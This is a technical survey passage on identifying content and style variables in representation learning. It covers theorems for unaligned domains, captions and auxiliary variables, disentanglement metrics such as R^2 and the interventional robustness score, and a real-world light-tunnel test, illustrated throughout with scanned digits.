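$$x^{(n)} = f(c, s^{(n)}), \qquad c \sim p_c, \qquad s^{(n)} \sim p_s^{(n)}, \qquad n = 1, \dots, N.$$

The learner has no paired views of a digit here, so it compares whole collections. It looks for an invertible encoder whose content outputs have the same distribution in every domain. Invertibility again prevents the encoder from returning a constant.

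Let $c$ be standard normal, and let the grain strength $s$ be normal with variance 1 and mean 0 for the first clerk and 1 for the second. The rotated content $(c+s)/\sqrt2$ has mean 0 in the first clerk's images and about 0.71 in the second's, so the learner rejects it.

This only works if both clerks scanned the same mix of shapes. Suppose 30% of the first clerk's digits are low and 70% of the second clerk's are. A classifier that uses only matched outputs must label the same fraction $r$ of each clerk's digits "low". Its error rates on the two clerks are then at least $|0.3 - r|$ and $|0.7 - r|$, which add up to at least 0.4, so its average error over the two clerks is at least 20% however good the encoder is. Unequal mixes are also why the grain predicts the label. If the training images have labels, the engineer can resample them until the mixes agree.

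### Why matching is not enough

The weakness of matching distributions is clearest in image translation, where a network can match the target domain's distribution and still change an image's content. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, which the reflection $m(x) = 2\mu - x$ leaves unchanged. If $T$ is the correct translation, applying $T$ after the reflection gives the same output distribution as applying $T$ alone, but it may turn a 4 into a 3. Several existing translators did change the identity of digits when they only had to rotate them.

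A content encoder can exploit a similar symmetry. In the example of the two clerks, consider the encoder

$$\hat c = c + \left(s - \tfrac12\right)^2, \qquad \hat s = s.$$

The quantity $s - \tfrac12$ has a mean of $-\tfrac12$ for one clerk and $\tfrac12$ for the other, so its square has the same distribution for both. The learned content therefore has the same distribution in both domains. The encoder is also invertible, yet increasing the grain $s$ from 0.5 to 2.5 raises the learned content by 4.

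Theorists exclude such cases with an assumption called domain variability, which Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022) state in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*. It requires at least two domains to give different probabilities to any set of content–style combinations that has positive probability in every domain, unless the set consists of certain contents with every possible style. Matching implies that images with $\hat c$ in a given region are equally common in every domain. Under this assumption, the region must therefore correspond to certain contents with every possible style, so $\hat c$ can't depend on style.

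No finite number of domains can satisfy this assumption as stated if style is continuous. In the example, grain between 0 and 1 has a probability of about 34% for both clerks. More generally, a theorem of Lyapunov implies that for any finite number of continuous distributions, there is a set with probability one half under all of them. Kong and colleagues argue that such coincidences are very unlikely when there are many different domains. This may be true of the sets that a trained encoder produces, which are the only ones the proof needs, but then the guarantee depends on the encoder not producing a set with equal probability in every domain.

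### Independence between content and style

Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, also assume that the content block is independent of the style block, though variables within a block may depend on one another. They require the learned blocks to be independent too, and prove that the encoder recovers both blocks from as few as two domains if the domain variability assumption holds.

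With the two clerks, independence is enough to rule out the bad encoder even though domain variability fails. Consider how much more common an image is in the second domain than in the first. Content has the same density in both, so it cancels from the ratio:

$$\frac{p_c(c)\,p_s^{(2)}(s)}{p_c(c)\,p_s^{(1)}(s)} = e^{\,s - 1/2}.$$

If the learned blocks are independent and the learned content matches, the learned content cancels too, so the ratio depends only on $\hat s$. The learned style therefore determines the true grain. With one variable in each block, the learned style must be an invertible function of the grain. Since the learned content is independent of the grain, and the encoder is invertible, the learned content must be a function of $c$.

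Shrestha and Fu also remove the need to know the number of content and style variables. With too many style outputs, an encoder could put the whole image into style and return a constant as content, which would satisfy both the matching and independence conditions. They therefore choose the encoder that meets both conditions with the fewest style outputs. This keeps content out of the style block, and both blocks remain identifiable as long as each has at least as many outputs as it needs.

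Kong and colleagues make the stronger assumption that all hidden variables are independent of each other within each domain. Shrestha and Fu note that Xie and colleagues relied on the same conditions for image translation in 2023. The stronger assumption lets Kong and colleagues' theory recover the individual style variables, up to their order and an invertible, possibly nonlinear, transformation of each one. This requires at least $2n_s + 1$ sufficiently different domains, where $n_s$ is the number of style variables. The theory recovers the content only as a block.

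In simulations with two content and two style variables, the score for recovering content ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) was 0.59 with three domains, 0.74 with five and 0.85 with nine. However, the classifier uses style as well as content, because in the model the label may also depend on style once the learner has undone each domain's effect on it.

Both kinds of independence fail when low digits are mostly green.

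### Perpendicular effects

Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, allow content and style to depend on each other. They assume instead that the two blocks meet the condition of independent mechanism analysis, so that small changes of content and of style move the image in perpendicular directions. If $J_c$ and $J_s$ are the matrices of derivatives of $f$ with respect to content and style, the condition is

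$$J_s^\top J_c = 0.$$

In their theorem, matching and domain variability identify the content block, and the perpendicularity condition then identifies the style block, provided that each style variable has its own effect on the image. This works because once the learned content ignores style, the true and learned style directions in image space coincide. A change of content moves the image perpendicular to those directions, so it can't change the learned style.

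If the directions are only within an angle $\xi$ of perpendicular, the theorem still recovers the content, but some content may leak into the learned style:

$$\|J_c \hat s\| \le \frac{\sin \xi}{\sigma_{\min}}\, \|J_c\|.$$

The left-hand side measures how strongly the learned style responds to content, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest change in the image that a unit change in the learned style can produce. With $\xi = 10°$ and the other two quantities equal to 1, a small change in content changes the learned style by at most 17% of that amount.

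For a classifier that uses only content, the perpendicularity condition therefore adds nothing to the theorem, and it can't replace domain variability either. Suppose that an image has just two pixels, with brightness $c$ and $s$, so that the true directions are perpendicular. An encoder can return

$$\hat c = c + \left(s - \tfrac12\right)^2, \qquad \hat s = \left(s - \tfrac12\right)e^{-2c}.$$

This encoder still mixes the grain into the content, even though it is invertible, its content matches across the two clerks, and its content and style directions are perpendicular everywhere.

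Most of the experiments involve generating images. In one, Timilsina and colleagues coloured the digits in one domain and the backgrounds in the other, with colours that depended on the digit. Their network kept the colours steady while it varied the digit. A network that assumed block independence did not, and neither did their network without the penalty for non-perpendicular directions.

They also translated animal faces between cats, dogs and wild animals. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, their method scored 7.1 and the block-independence method 10.5. For translation between male and female faces, the scores were 12.9 and 24.6. These scores don't measure how much style remains in the learned content. The choice of domains defines what counts as content, much as the choice of augmentations does. For the animal faces, pose is content and species is style, so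 a classifier built on this content could not tell a cat from a dog.

### When the content changes too

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, rely on changes between environments rather than matching distributions. They assume that the hidden variables form a causal graph, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise, and that these functions or the noise change sufficiently between environments. They prove that a learner can then recover the graph, and each variable up to mixing with certain direct causes.

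If shape influences ink colour, the learned colour variable may contain some information about shape, but the learned shape variable contains none about colour. This suits a classifier that relies on shape. The result requires many environments, at least eight for one content and one style variable. The distribution of shapes must also change between environments, whereas distribution matching requires it to stay the same.

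### A single aligned pair

A few known pairs can make up for many missing ones. Shrestha and colleagues assume that an unknown invertible function maps each image in one domain to its counterpart in the other, and that each input variable affects only some of the outputs. Each input variable must also be the only one that affects every output in some group. Among the translations that match the target distribution and agree with one known pair, the learner chooses the one with the fewest nonzero derivatives.

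The sparsity condition first limits the possible errors to reordering the variables and transforming each one separately. Matching then leaves only finitely many transformations, such as the reflection above. The reflection moves every point except the mean, so a single randomly chosen pair rules it out with probability one. A similar argument rules out the reorderings. Shrestha and colleagues find that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

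An engineer could then use each image and its translation as a pair of views, so that the difference between the domains counts as style. For the clerks, this would work only if the grain were a fixed function of the image, because random grain gives each digit many possible counterparts.

### Captions and other sensors

When every image has a caption, the caption can serve as the second view. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extend the theory of paired views to this case. Each modality has its own mixing function and its own private variables, such as camera noise:

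$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde s, m_2).$$

The content $c$ is the same in both modalities, the style may change from $s$ to $\tilde s$, and the private variables $m_1$ and $m_2$ are independent of each other and of everything else. Two encoders, one per modality, are trained to give matching outputs for each pair while keeping their outputs spread out. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that this block-identifies the content, even when content influences style. But the doubly wrapped square from the theory of augmentations also minimises their entropy objective, so invertibility is guaranteed only locally.

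For the scanned digits, captions have an advantage over augmentations because the grain appears only in the image, so the encoder discards it without anyone having to imitate it. But if each clerk also words captions distinctively, both the grain and the wording identify the clerk. The private variables are then no longer independent, and the clerk's identity becomes part of the shared content.

Captions also leave out some properties of an image, which Cai and colleagues call selection bias, and sometimes misstate others, which they call perturbation bias. If captions never mention the size of a digit and occasionally give the wrong ink colour, the corrected theorem guarantees that the ideal representation depends only on shape, even if size and colour are correlated with shape or influence it.

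Poor captions can therefore help or harm, depending on the task. Leaving ink colour out of the captions makes the encoder ignore it, which helps if colour is irrelevant but loses useful information if a later task needs it. CLAP, a method discussed later, randomly alters text to make the encoder ignore irrelevant details.

The theorem describes an exact optimum, at which the encoder would exclude colour even if only one caption in a hundred named the wrong colour. A trained encoder would probably keep colour, because such rare errors barely reduce alignment. The model also assumes that every caption omits the same properties, whereas real captions mention colour for some images and not for others.

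### Invariance as the common principle

Pairs, domains and captions all provide something that stays the same across observations. Yao, Rancati and colleagues show in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that 30 existing identification results are special cases of one theorem based on this invariance. The invariant can be a hidden variable's value across two views, or only its distribution across two domains.

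The theorem also covers views that overlap only partly. Suppose a colour photograph of a digit shows its shape, stroke thickness and hue, a grey scan shows its shape and thickness, and a tablet records its shape and pen speed. Aligning the photograph with the scan identifies shape and thickness as one block. Aligning all three identifies shape alone, so including the tablet lets an engineer ignore thickness. The engineer must know which views share a block and how many variables the block contains.

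The learned block must be invariant across the relevant observations and must keep all the information about the shared variables. Yao and colleagues list maximum entropy among the ways to enforce the second constraint, but the wrapped square shows that high entropy doesn't guarantee that this information is kept.

The theorem also assumes that no function that depends on a variable outside the shared block is invariant. This assumption fails for the two clerks, because $c + (s - \tfrac12)^2$ depends on $s$ but is invariant across them. The general theorem therefore does not settle whether a particular set of domains is sufficient.

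Variables outside the shared blocks are generally not identifiable, but Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible encoder can identify them when they are independent of the shared variables. Shrestha and Fu likewise use independence to recover style.

The invariance need not have a causal meaning. In a simulation with three variables in a causal chain, Yao and colleagues changed the distribution of the middle variable while cutting its links to both neighbours. The third variable still depended on the middle variable's old value, so the change does not correspond to a causal intervention. They argue from this example that existing methods for interventional data need only a suitable invariance of distributions.

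They also tested the principle on videos of ants, where they trained a classifier to detect grooming and used it to estimate how a chemical affected that behavior. Training added a penalty when the classifier's loss differed between videos. Without the penalty, the average error in the estimated effect was as large as the effect. With a penalty weight of 100, the error fell to 20% of the effect. Much larger weights made the classifier less accurate because it discarded useful information to make the losses equal.

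### Inferring environments from time or place

Some datasets aren't divided into domains, but each example has a date, a location or some other auxiliary variable $Z$. Lin and colleagues proved that images and labels alone aren't enough to identify which features are invariant, so their method, ZIN, uses $Z$ to infer the domains.

A function $\rho$ assigns each example to $K$ environments in proportions $\rho^{(1)}(Z), \dots, \rho^{(K)}(Z)$ that add up to 1. Let $R(w, g)$ be the average loss of a classifier $w$ on the representation $g$, and let $R_k$ be the part of that average that comes from environment $k$. ZIN solves

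$$\min_{g,\,w}\; \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w, g) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[R_k(w, g) - R_k(w_k, g)\big].$$

Each $w_k$ is a classifier fitted to one environment. If it does better there than the shared classifier $w$, the relation between representation and label must differ between environments, and the penalty is positive. The function $\rho$ is trained to find the division that maximizes the penalty, and the encoder is trained to find features that avoid a penalty under every division.

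With logarithmic loss, unlimited data and sufficiently flexible classifiers, the objective reduces to

$$\min_g \; H(Y \mid g(X)) + \lambda \max_\rho\, I(Y; E \mid g(X)),$$

where $E$ is the inferred environment. The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known. The second is how much the environment would reduce that uncertainty.

Lin and colleagues derive conditions on $Z$ that are both sufficient and necessary for ZIN to find the invariant features in a fairly general setting. Once the content is known, $Z$ must reveal nothing more about the label:

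$$H(Y \mid c, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid c) \quad \text{for every } \rho.$$

Otherwise some division would penalise the content itself. This could happen if one clerk mislabelled more digits than the other and $Z$ recorded the clerk. In addition, for each spurious feature $s_j$ there must be some division that exposes its unstable relation to the label:

$$H(Y \mid s_j) - H(Y \mid s_j, \rho(Z)) > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

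If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time on every date, no division by date could reveal that it was spurious.

In the coloured-digit example, the penalty needs a large weight. Suppose that in the shape world, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first half of the year and 90% in the second, and that $Z$ is the date. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.81 bits given shape, 0.61 given colour and 0.51 given both. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the penalty is zero for shape but only 0.014 bits for colour and 0.012 for both. Shape alone gives the lowest total only if $\lambda$ is greater than about 24. With a smaller weight, ZIN would use colour even though the date perfectly identifies when colour's agreement with the label changes.

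Unlike distribution matching, ZIN doesn't need the same mix of shapes in every environment, because it compares labels only among examples with the same representation. But it needs labels, and it may discard content that doesn't help predict them.

The table summarises what each kind of data requires and what a learner can recover from it.

| Data | What must be recorded | Assumption that carries the result | What is recovered |
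|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned domains (Kong and colleagues) | Domain of each image | All hidden variables independent within a domain; domain variability | Content block; with $2n_s + 1$ suitable domains, each style variable |
| Unaligned domains (Shrestha and Fu) | Domain of each image | Content independent of style; domain variability | Content and style blocks |
| Unaligned domains (Timilsina and colleagues) | Domain of each image | Domain variability for content; perpendicular effects for style | Content and style blocks |
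| Environments with changing content (Ng and colleagues) | Environment of each image | Causal model with Gaussian noise; sufficient changes throughout | Causal graph; each variable, possibly mixed with certain direct causes |
| Domains with one aligned pair (Shrestha and colleagues) | Domain of each image and one pair | Fixed invertible translation with sparse effects | The translation between the domains |
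| Images with captions (Daunhawer and colleagues) | Which caption belongs to which image | Shared content; changing style; independent private variables | Content block, with invertibility guaranteed only locally |
| Images with flawed captions (Cai and colleagues) | Which caption belongs to which image | The same properties omitted throughout; random misstatements | Properties neither omitted nor misstated, locally |
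| Partly overlapping views (Yao and colleagues) | Which views share a block, and its size | Invariance fails for any function of other variables; no shared information lost | Each shared block |
| Labelled images with time or place (Lin and colleagues) | Label and auxiliary variable | Auxiliary variable uninformative given content, but able to expose every spurious feature | Features with a stable relation to the label |

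## Measuring whether content and style have been separated

The guarantees for pairs, domains and captions all apply to an ideal encoder, and a trained encoder may fall well short of it. To test how well an encoder separates content from style, researchers usually train it on simulated or rendered images, whose true content and style they know, and check which of these variables they can predict from the representation.

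### Predicting content and style from the representation

The tester freezes the encoder and fits a regression $r$ that predicts a true variable $v$ from the representation $\hat c$. On new images, the score is the share of the variance that the regression explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v - r(\hat c))}{\operatorname{Var}(v)}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than always guessing the average. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) still uses this formula to score whole blocks of variables. The regression should normally be nonlinear, because block identification allows the encoder to return any invertible function of the content, and a linear regression may miss content that the encoder has transformed nonlinearly.

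Von Kügelgen and colleagues applied this test to the simulations mentioned earlier, with five content and five style variables. They drew the content from a normal distribution and the style from another whose mean could depend linearly on the content. A small random network mixed the ten variables into observations. They used InfoNCE to train an encoder with five outputs, and averaged the results over three runs.

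| Chance that each style variable changes | Variables correlated within each block | Style depends on content | $R^2$ for content | $R^2$ for style | $R^2$ for style, linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 75% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

They concluded that the encoder had block-identified the content in all four settings. The content scores support the claim that the representation contains nearly all the information about content. But block identification also requires that it contain nothing else, and the style score rises from 0.07 to 0.80.

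In the third row, content and style are independent, so content can't predict style. The style score of 0.37 therefore comes from style information that the encoder stored in its spare outputs. In the last row, style depends on content, so even a perfect content encoder would get a high style score. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the 0.80 comes from this dependence and how much from stored style.

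### Why a high style score need not mean leakage

Suppose that the content $c$ and a noise variable $n$ are independent standard normal variables, and that style is $s = 2c + n$. An encoder that returns exactly $c$ has separated content from style perfectly. But the best prediction of $s$ from $c$ is $2c$, which has a variance of 4, while $s$ has a variance of 5. The style score is therefore

$$R^2 = \frac{4}{4 + 1} = 0.80.$$

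Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, give the general formula. If $s = ac + n$ and the representation depends only on $c$, then

$$R^2(s, \hat c) = \frac{a^2 \operatorname{Var}(c)}{a^2 \operatorname{Var}(c) + \operatorname{Var}(n)}\; R^2(c, \hat c).$$

The style score of a perfect encoder can be anything from almost 0 to almost 1, depending on the noise. $R^2$ has been called "a metric for predictability, not for identifiability".

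Comparing the style score with 0.80, the value for the true content, helps but does not fully solve the problem, because a leak can raise or lower the score. The table shows four encoders for the same example. The last column shows how much each encoder's output changes when $s$ rises by 1 and $c$ stays fixed.

| Encoder returns | $R^2$ for content | $R^2$ for style | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
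| $c$ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| $c + 0.1s$ | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.1 |
| $c - 0.1s$ | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.1 |
| $s$ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |

The third encoder leaks style but has a lower style score than the perfect one, because the leak partly cancels the information about style that the content carries. The last encoder returns only style and still scores 0.80 for content. If the noise had a variance of 0.01, this encoder would score 0.998, so a high content score doesn't prove success either.

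Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three related hidden variables, where the representation was supposed to contain only the first. A well-trained encoder scored 0.998 on that variable, but also 0.75 and 0.80 on the two it should have excluded. When they deliberately mixed those two variables into the encoder's output, the scores for them fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so selecting for low style scores would have favored the corrupted encoder.

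In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) also found that $R^2$ rose with correlation between the hidden variables when they removed some of those variables from the representation, because the remaining variables partly predicted the missing ones. This is the relevant case for separating content from style, since the representation should leave style out. They did find $R^2$ more reliable than two other common scores, including when the hidden variables were correlated, but their test of correlation used encoders that kept every variable.

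They also recommend reporting the score of a random representation as a baseline. The mean correlation coefficient, which matches each true variable with its most similar output, reached 0.83 when the representation was random numbers with half as many outputs as samples. $R^2$ stayed near zero in the same tests, though it needed at least about 500 samples to be reliable when the encoder was nonlinear.

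### Fixing content and changing style

A more direct test is to hold the content fixed, change the style and measure how far the representation moves. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, turned this into a score. For each content value $c$, they find the change of style that moves the average representation furthest:

$$m(c) = \sup_{s'} \big\| \mathbb{E}[\hat c \mid do(c)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat c \mid do(c, s')] \big\|.$$

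The notation $do(c)$ means that the tester sets the content, rather than selecting images that happen to have it. The interventional robustness score is then

$$\text{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_c[m(c)]}{M},$$

where $M$ is the largest movement from the overall average when everything may change. A score of 1 means that changes of style have no effect.

Suppose the tester applies this test to the encoders above, using images made with every combination of $c = \pm 1$ and $s = \pm 2$. For the encoder that returns $c - 0.1s$, changing the style moves the output by at most 0.2 from its average for a given content. The largest movement from the overall average is 1.2, so the score is $1 - 0.2/1.2 \approx 0.83$. The encoder that returns $c$ scores 1, and the one that returns $s$ scores 0. The combination $c = 1$ and $s = -2$ would almost never occur in the original data because it requires $n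 = -4$, but a style intervention can easily produce it.

This test doesn't show whether the encoder has kept all the content. If there are two content variables and the encoder returns only the first, it still scores a perfect 1. The tester therefore also needs the $R^2$ for content, ideally on images in which content and style vary independently, so that content can't be predicted from style.

Suter and colleagues tried the score on five kinds of variational autoencoder, each with ten outputs, trained on simple shapes. One output seemed to measure only the shape's size. It ranked in the top 18% on one standard measure of separation and the top third on another, but in the bottom 4% for robustness, because moving or rotating the shape could change it considerably. The standard measures covered one factor at a time, so they didn't capture the combined effect of several. These are small models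 from 2018, but the score is still used. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026), for instance, includes it among the four measures in its main ranking of speech and signal models.

If the tester can't make new images, a statistical test can partly replace the intervention. Among images with the same content, the output of a perfect encoder doesn't depend on style:

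$$\hat c \perp s \mid c.$$

Yao and colleagues test this condition for each true variable and count how often the result differs from what the theory predicts. In their simulation, the well-trained encoder had an average of 0.12 errors and the corrupted one had 2. Even a perfect encoder would average up to 0.10, because two variables should be absent and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

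Their count has two weaknesses. It treats a tiny leak and a large one alike, given enough data to detect both. It also requires style to vary among images with the same content. If the noise in the example had zero variance, so that $s = 2c$ exactly, no test on existing images could distinguish an encoder that measures shape from one that measures hue. Only new images that break the usual link between hue and shape would show the difference.

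### When training only approaches the optimum

A failed test doesn't contradict the theorems, which cover only exact minimisers. An encoder close to the minimum is not necessarily close to the ideal representation.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study classifiers and language models that compute probabilities of the form

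$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation of the input, a list of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a vector for each label. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and the vectors of at least one of them vary in every direction of the space, then an invertible linear map relates their representations. But nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if there are at least $M + 1$ labels, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models, a standard measure of how much their probabilities differ, can be as small as one likes while no linear map relates their representations.

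Their construction rearranges the classes. Suppose a model represents images of the digits 0 to 4 as five evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A second model uses the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. In both models, the vector for each label points in the direction of that digit's images and has length $\rho$. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. With $\rho = 10$, both models give the correct digit a probability of about 99.8%, and the divergence between them is about 0.02. With $\rho = 20$, the divergence falls to about 0.00004, although the representations haven't changed. The models disagree only about which wrong digits are more likely, and these probabilities have almost no effect on the divergence.

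When each image has only one label, two classifiers can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10 performed similarly well but had substantially different representations, apparently for a similar reason.

They also define a stricter distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, under which close models do have similar representations. If the distance between two models is at most $\epsilon$, the measured dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$. This distance reflects differences between very small probabilities, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence almost ignores. In synthetic experiments, wider networks learned models that were closer in this sense and had more similar representations.

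The theorem shows that a result about exact equality needn't have an approximate version. It doesn't imply that style will leak. In the example with five digits, both models separate the classes perfectly and differ only in which classes are neighbours. Style did leak in the rotated encoder from the discussion of paired views, which mixed style into its output while barely reducing alignment.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

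The theorems also apply only when the data satisfy their assumptions exactly, which real images rarely do. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) examine which identifiability results for unpaired data still hold when the data slightly violate the assumptions.

Their positive result concerns mixing functions that are close to a local isometry, which preserves small distances, so that a small step in the hidden variables moves the image equally far whatever its direction or starting point. They measure the departure from this ideal by comparing the derivative of the mixing function, $Df$, with the nearest rotation. When there are as many observed as hidden variables, the measure is

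$$\Theta_p^p(f) = \int_\Omega \operatorname{dist}\big(Df(z), \text{SO}(d)\big)^p + \operatorname{dist}\big(Df(z)^{-1}, \text{SO}(d)\big)^p\, dz,$$

where $\text{SO}(d)$ is the set of rotations in $d$ dimensions and $\Omega$ is the region in which the hidden variables lie. The exponent $p$ controls how heavily large local departures count. A similar definition covers images, which have many more pixels than hidden variables.

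The proof first shows that if $\Theta$ is small and the density of the hidden variables is bounded above and below on a bounded region, the learner can recover these variables up to a linear map and a small error. This leaves an almost linear mixing problem, $x = Az + \eta(z)$, where the disturbance $\eta$ is small. The proof then shows that if the hidden variables are also independent and non-Gaussian, the learner can approximately recover $A$ and the individual variables. Buchholz and Schölkopf leave open what happens when the variables are only nearly independent or the data are finite.

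Other results are much less robust. If the mixing function is polynomial or piecewise linear, existing theorems show that it can be identified for certain distributions of the hidden variables. But such functions can approximate any continuous, one-to-one mixing function arbitrarily closely, including the false solutions that the theorems exclude. A learner with real data can't tell whether the true function is a polynomial or just very close to one, so the assumption helps little in practice.

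Buchholz and Schölkopf show this with two Gaussian variables and a piecewise linear mixing function that approximates the swirl described earlier. The existing theorem identifies this function up to a linear map, but the swirl leaves the distribution of the data almost unchanged, so the function is nearly impossible to distinguish from no mixing. When they started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, training moved it to a simple orthogonal transformation of the observed data, which left the hidden variables swirled together.

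The positive result is not guaranteed for ordinary images. Changing the ink colour alters more pixels in a thick digit than in a thin one. The same change in hue therefore moves the two images by different distances, so the mixing function is not an isometry.

### A test on a physical system

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a real optical device with known hidden variables. In their light tunnel, a camera photographs a coloured light source through two rotating polarizers. The hidden variables, which the experimenters control, are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. Each method should recover these five variables from the images and sensor readings. Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator to check whether failures came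 from the physical measurements.

A contrastive method received 10,000 images from each of six environments. One environment was unaltered, and in each of the other five the experimenters had shifted one of the variables. A second method, CITRIS, received sequences of images and a record of which variable the experimenters had changed at each step.

| Method | Measure | Ideal | Real data | Simulator |
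|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Mean correlation coefficient | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | Errors in the recovered causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | $R^2$ for the matching variable | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest $R^2$ for a different variable | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well in the simulator but not on the real images. (Even 0.891 may be somewhat too high, since Joshi and colleagues show that correlated variables can inflate this coefficient.) Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. The method assumes that the hidden variables completely determine the image, but the real lights flicker and the sensors add errors. The polarizers also change the strength of this noise, so a model that adds noise to a fixed image doesn't describe the noise correctly.

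CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Gamella and colleagues could not determine the cause. They had left out a step that the method's inventors used to select the best model, because that step requires the true hidden variables.

The third method, which is the closest to learning from paired views, aligned the camera image with other sensor readings and was supposed to recover the variables they share. When the second view came from light sensors, the method recovered all three colours, even though different colour settings can give similar readings, which violates the assumption of invertibility. When the second view was a direct measurement of a polarizer's angle, the method failed to recover the angle from the image, although this view satisfied the assumption almost perfectly. The image did contain the angle, because a network with the same architecture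 learned to predict it when trained on the true values. This failure too occurred both in the simulator and on real data, so it probably has more to do with training than with the physical device.

Gamella and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that all the methods "fail to recover" the hidden variables. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and others, they published a corrected version, which says that the methods don't recover the variables consistently. They also clarified that different tunnel settings produce different images, and corrected an error about $R^2$. They now explain that the third method's style scores shouldn't be near zero, because the hidden variables are correlated. Yao and colleagues, who include Locatello, cite the light-tunnel study when they warn about misreading this score.

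Later work has extended this kind of testing, but mostly in simulation. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated images and videos that let researchers choose whether a method's assumptions hold. *CIDER-FM* (2026) reuses the light-tunnel data, but to predict the red light's effect on a sensor from recorded variables, so it doesn't show whether newer methods can recover the hidden variables.

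### Checks when the true variables are unknown

Suter and colleagues called validation without known hidden variables an open research question, but an engineer with ordinary photographs can still run parts of the tests above.

Measuring the alignment loss on new pairs is a form of the fixed-content test, because the two views share content and differ in style. It doesn't require knowing the true variables, but the loss has to be compared with the distance between the representations of unrelated images. If the pairs come from the same edits as the training data, the test doesn't measure robustness to other kinds of style, so it is better to test on a few real pairs. In the example of the two clerks, the engineer could put a few hundred digits through both scanners and measure how far each digit's representation moves. This may be practical even when collecting enough pairs for training would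 be too expensive. The average movement can hide rare failures, so the engineer should also look at the largest movements.

When not even a few such pairs are available, the label can serve as a rough substitute for content. Yao and colleagues did this with the ant videos mentioned earlier, using the recorded behaviour as the label and exposure to a chemical as the property to exclude. They checked whether the output still depended on exposure among frames with the same behaviour. Of the 2,400 models, they considered only those with an accuracy above 80%. Among these, the models that passed this check gave significantly less biased estimates of the chemical's effect.

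For the digits, the same test would compare the two scanners' images of a single digit, such as 3. A difference would suggest a leak but not prove one, because one clerk's 3s might slant more than the other's, and slant can be part of the content. Passing the test wouldn't prove invariance either, as Fawkes and Evans showed for independence tests in general.

Training the encoder several times provides another check. If two encoders have both block-identified the content, each representation is an invertible function of the other, so a nonlinear regression should predict either one from the other almost perfectly. If it can't, at least one encoder has failed. A similar comparison would have revealed a problem with the contrastive method in the light tunnel, since its five runs on real data produced very different causal graphs. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they can all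 fail in the same way. If the engineer only recolours the digits, for instance, every run may store the scanner's grain.

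## Building a classifier on content and proving what it withstands

Suppose the encoder $g$ passes these checks and has block-identified the content in von Kügelgen and colleagues' sense, so its output is $h(c)$ for some invertible $h$. The engineer freezes the encoder and trains a classifier $w$ on its outputs for labelled images. The complete classifier is $k(x) = w(g(x))$.

### The guarantee

By the argument at the start, this classifier's output is $w(h(c))$ whatever the style. A style intervention also leaves content and label alone, so the pair $(c, y)$ has the same distribution $P$ under every distribution $F$ in the set $\mathcal{F}$. The expected loss is therefore

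$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[\ell(y, k(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(y, w(h(c)))\big],$$

which is the same number for every $F$. The worst-case style risk equals the ordinary risk. If the classifier errs on 3% of ordinary test images, it will err on 3% of them however anybody recolours the digits, even if an adversary studies the classifier and picks the worst ink for each digit.

The guarantee requires the distribution of content and label to stay fixed. Suppose sloppiness is part of a digit's content, and the classifier errs on 1% of neat digits and 11% of sloppy ones. Its error is 3% when 20% of the digits are sloppy, but 7% in an archive where 60% are, even though no prediction depends on style. The guarantee also requires the encoder to return $h(c)$ for the new styles. Training supports this only for images that $f$ can produce and whose styles are like those it covered.

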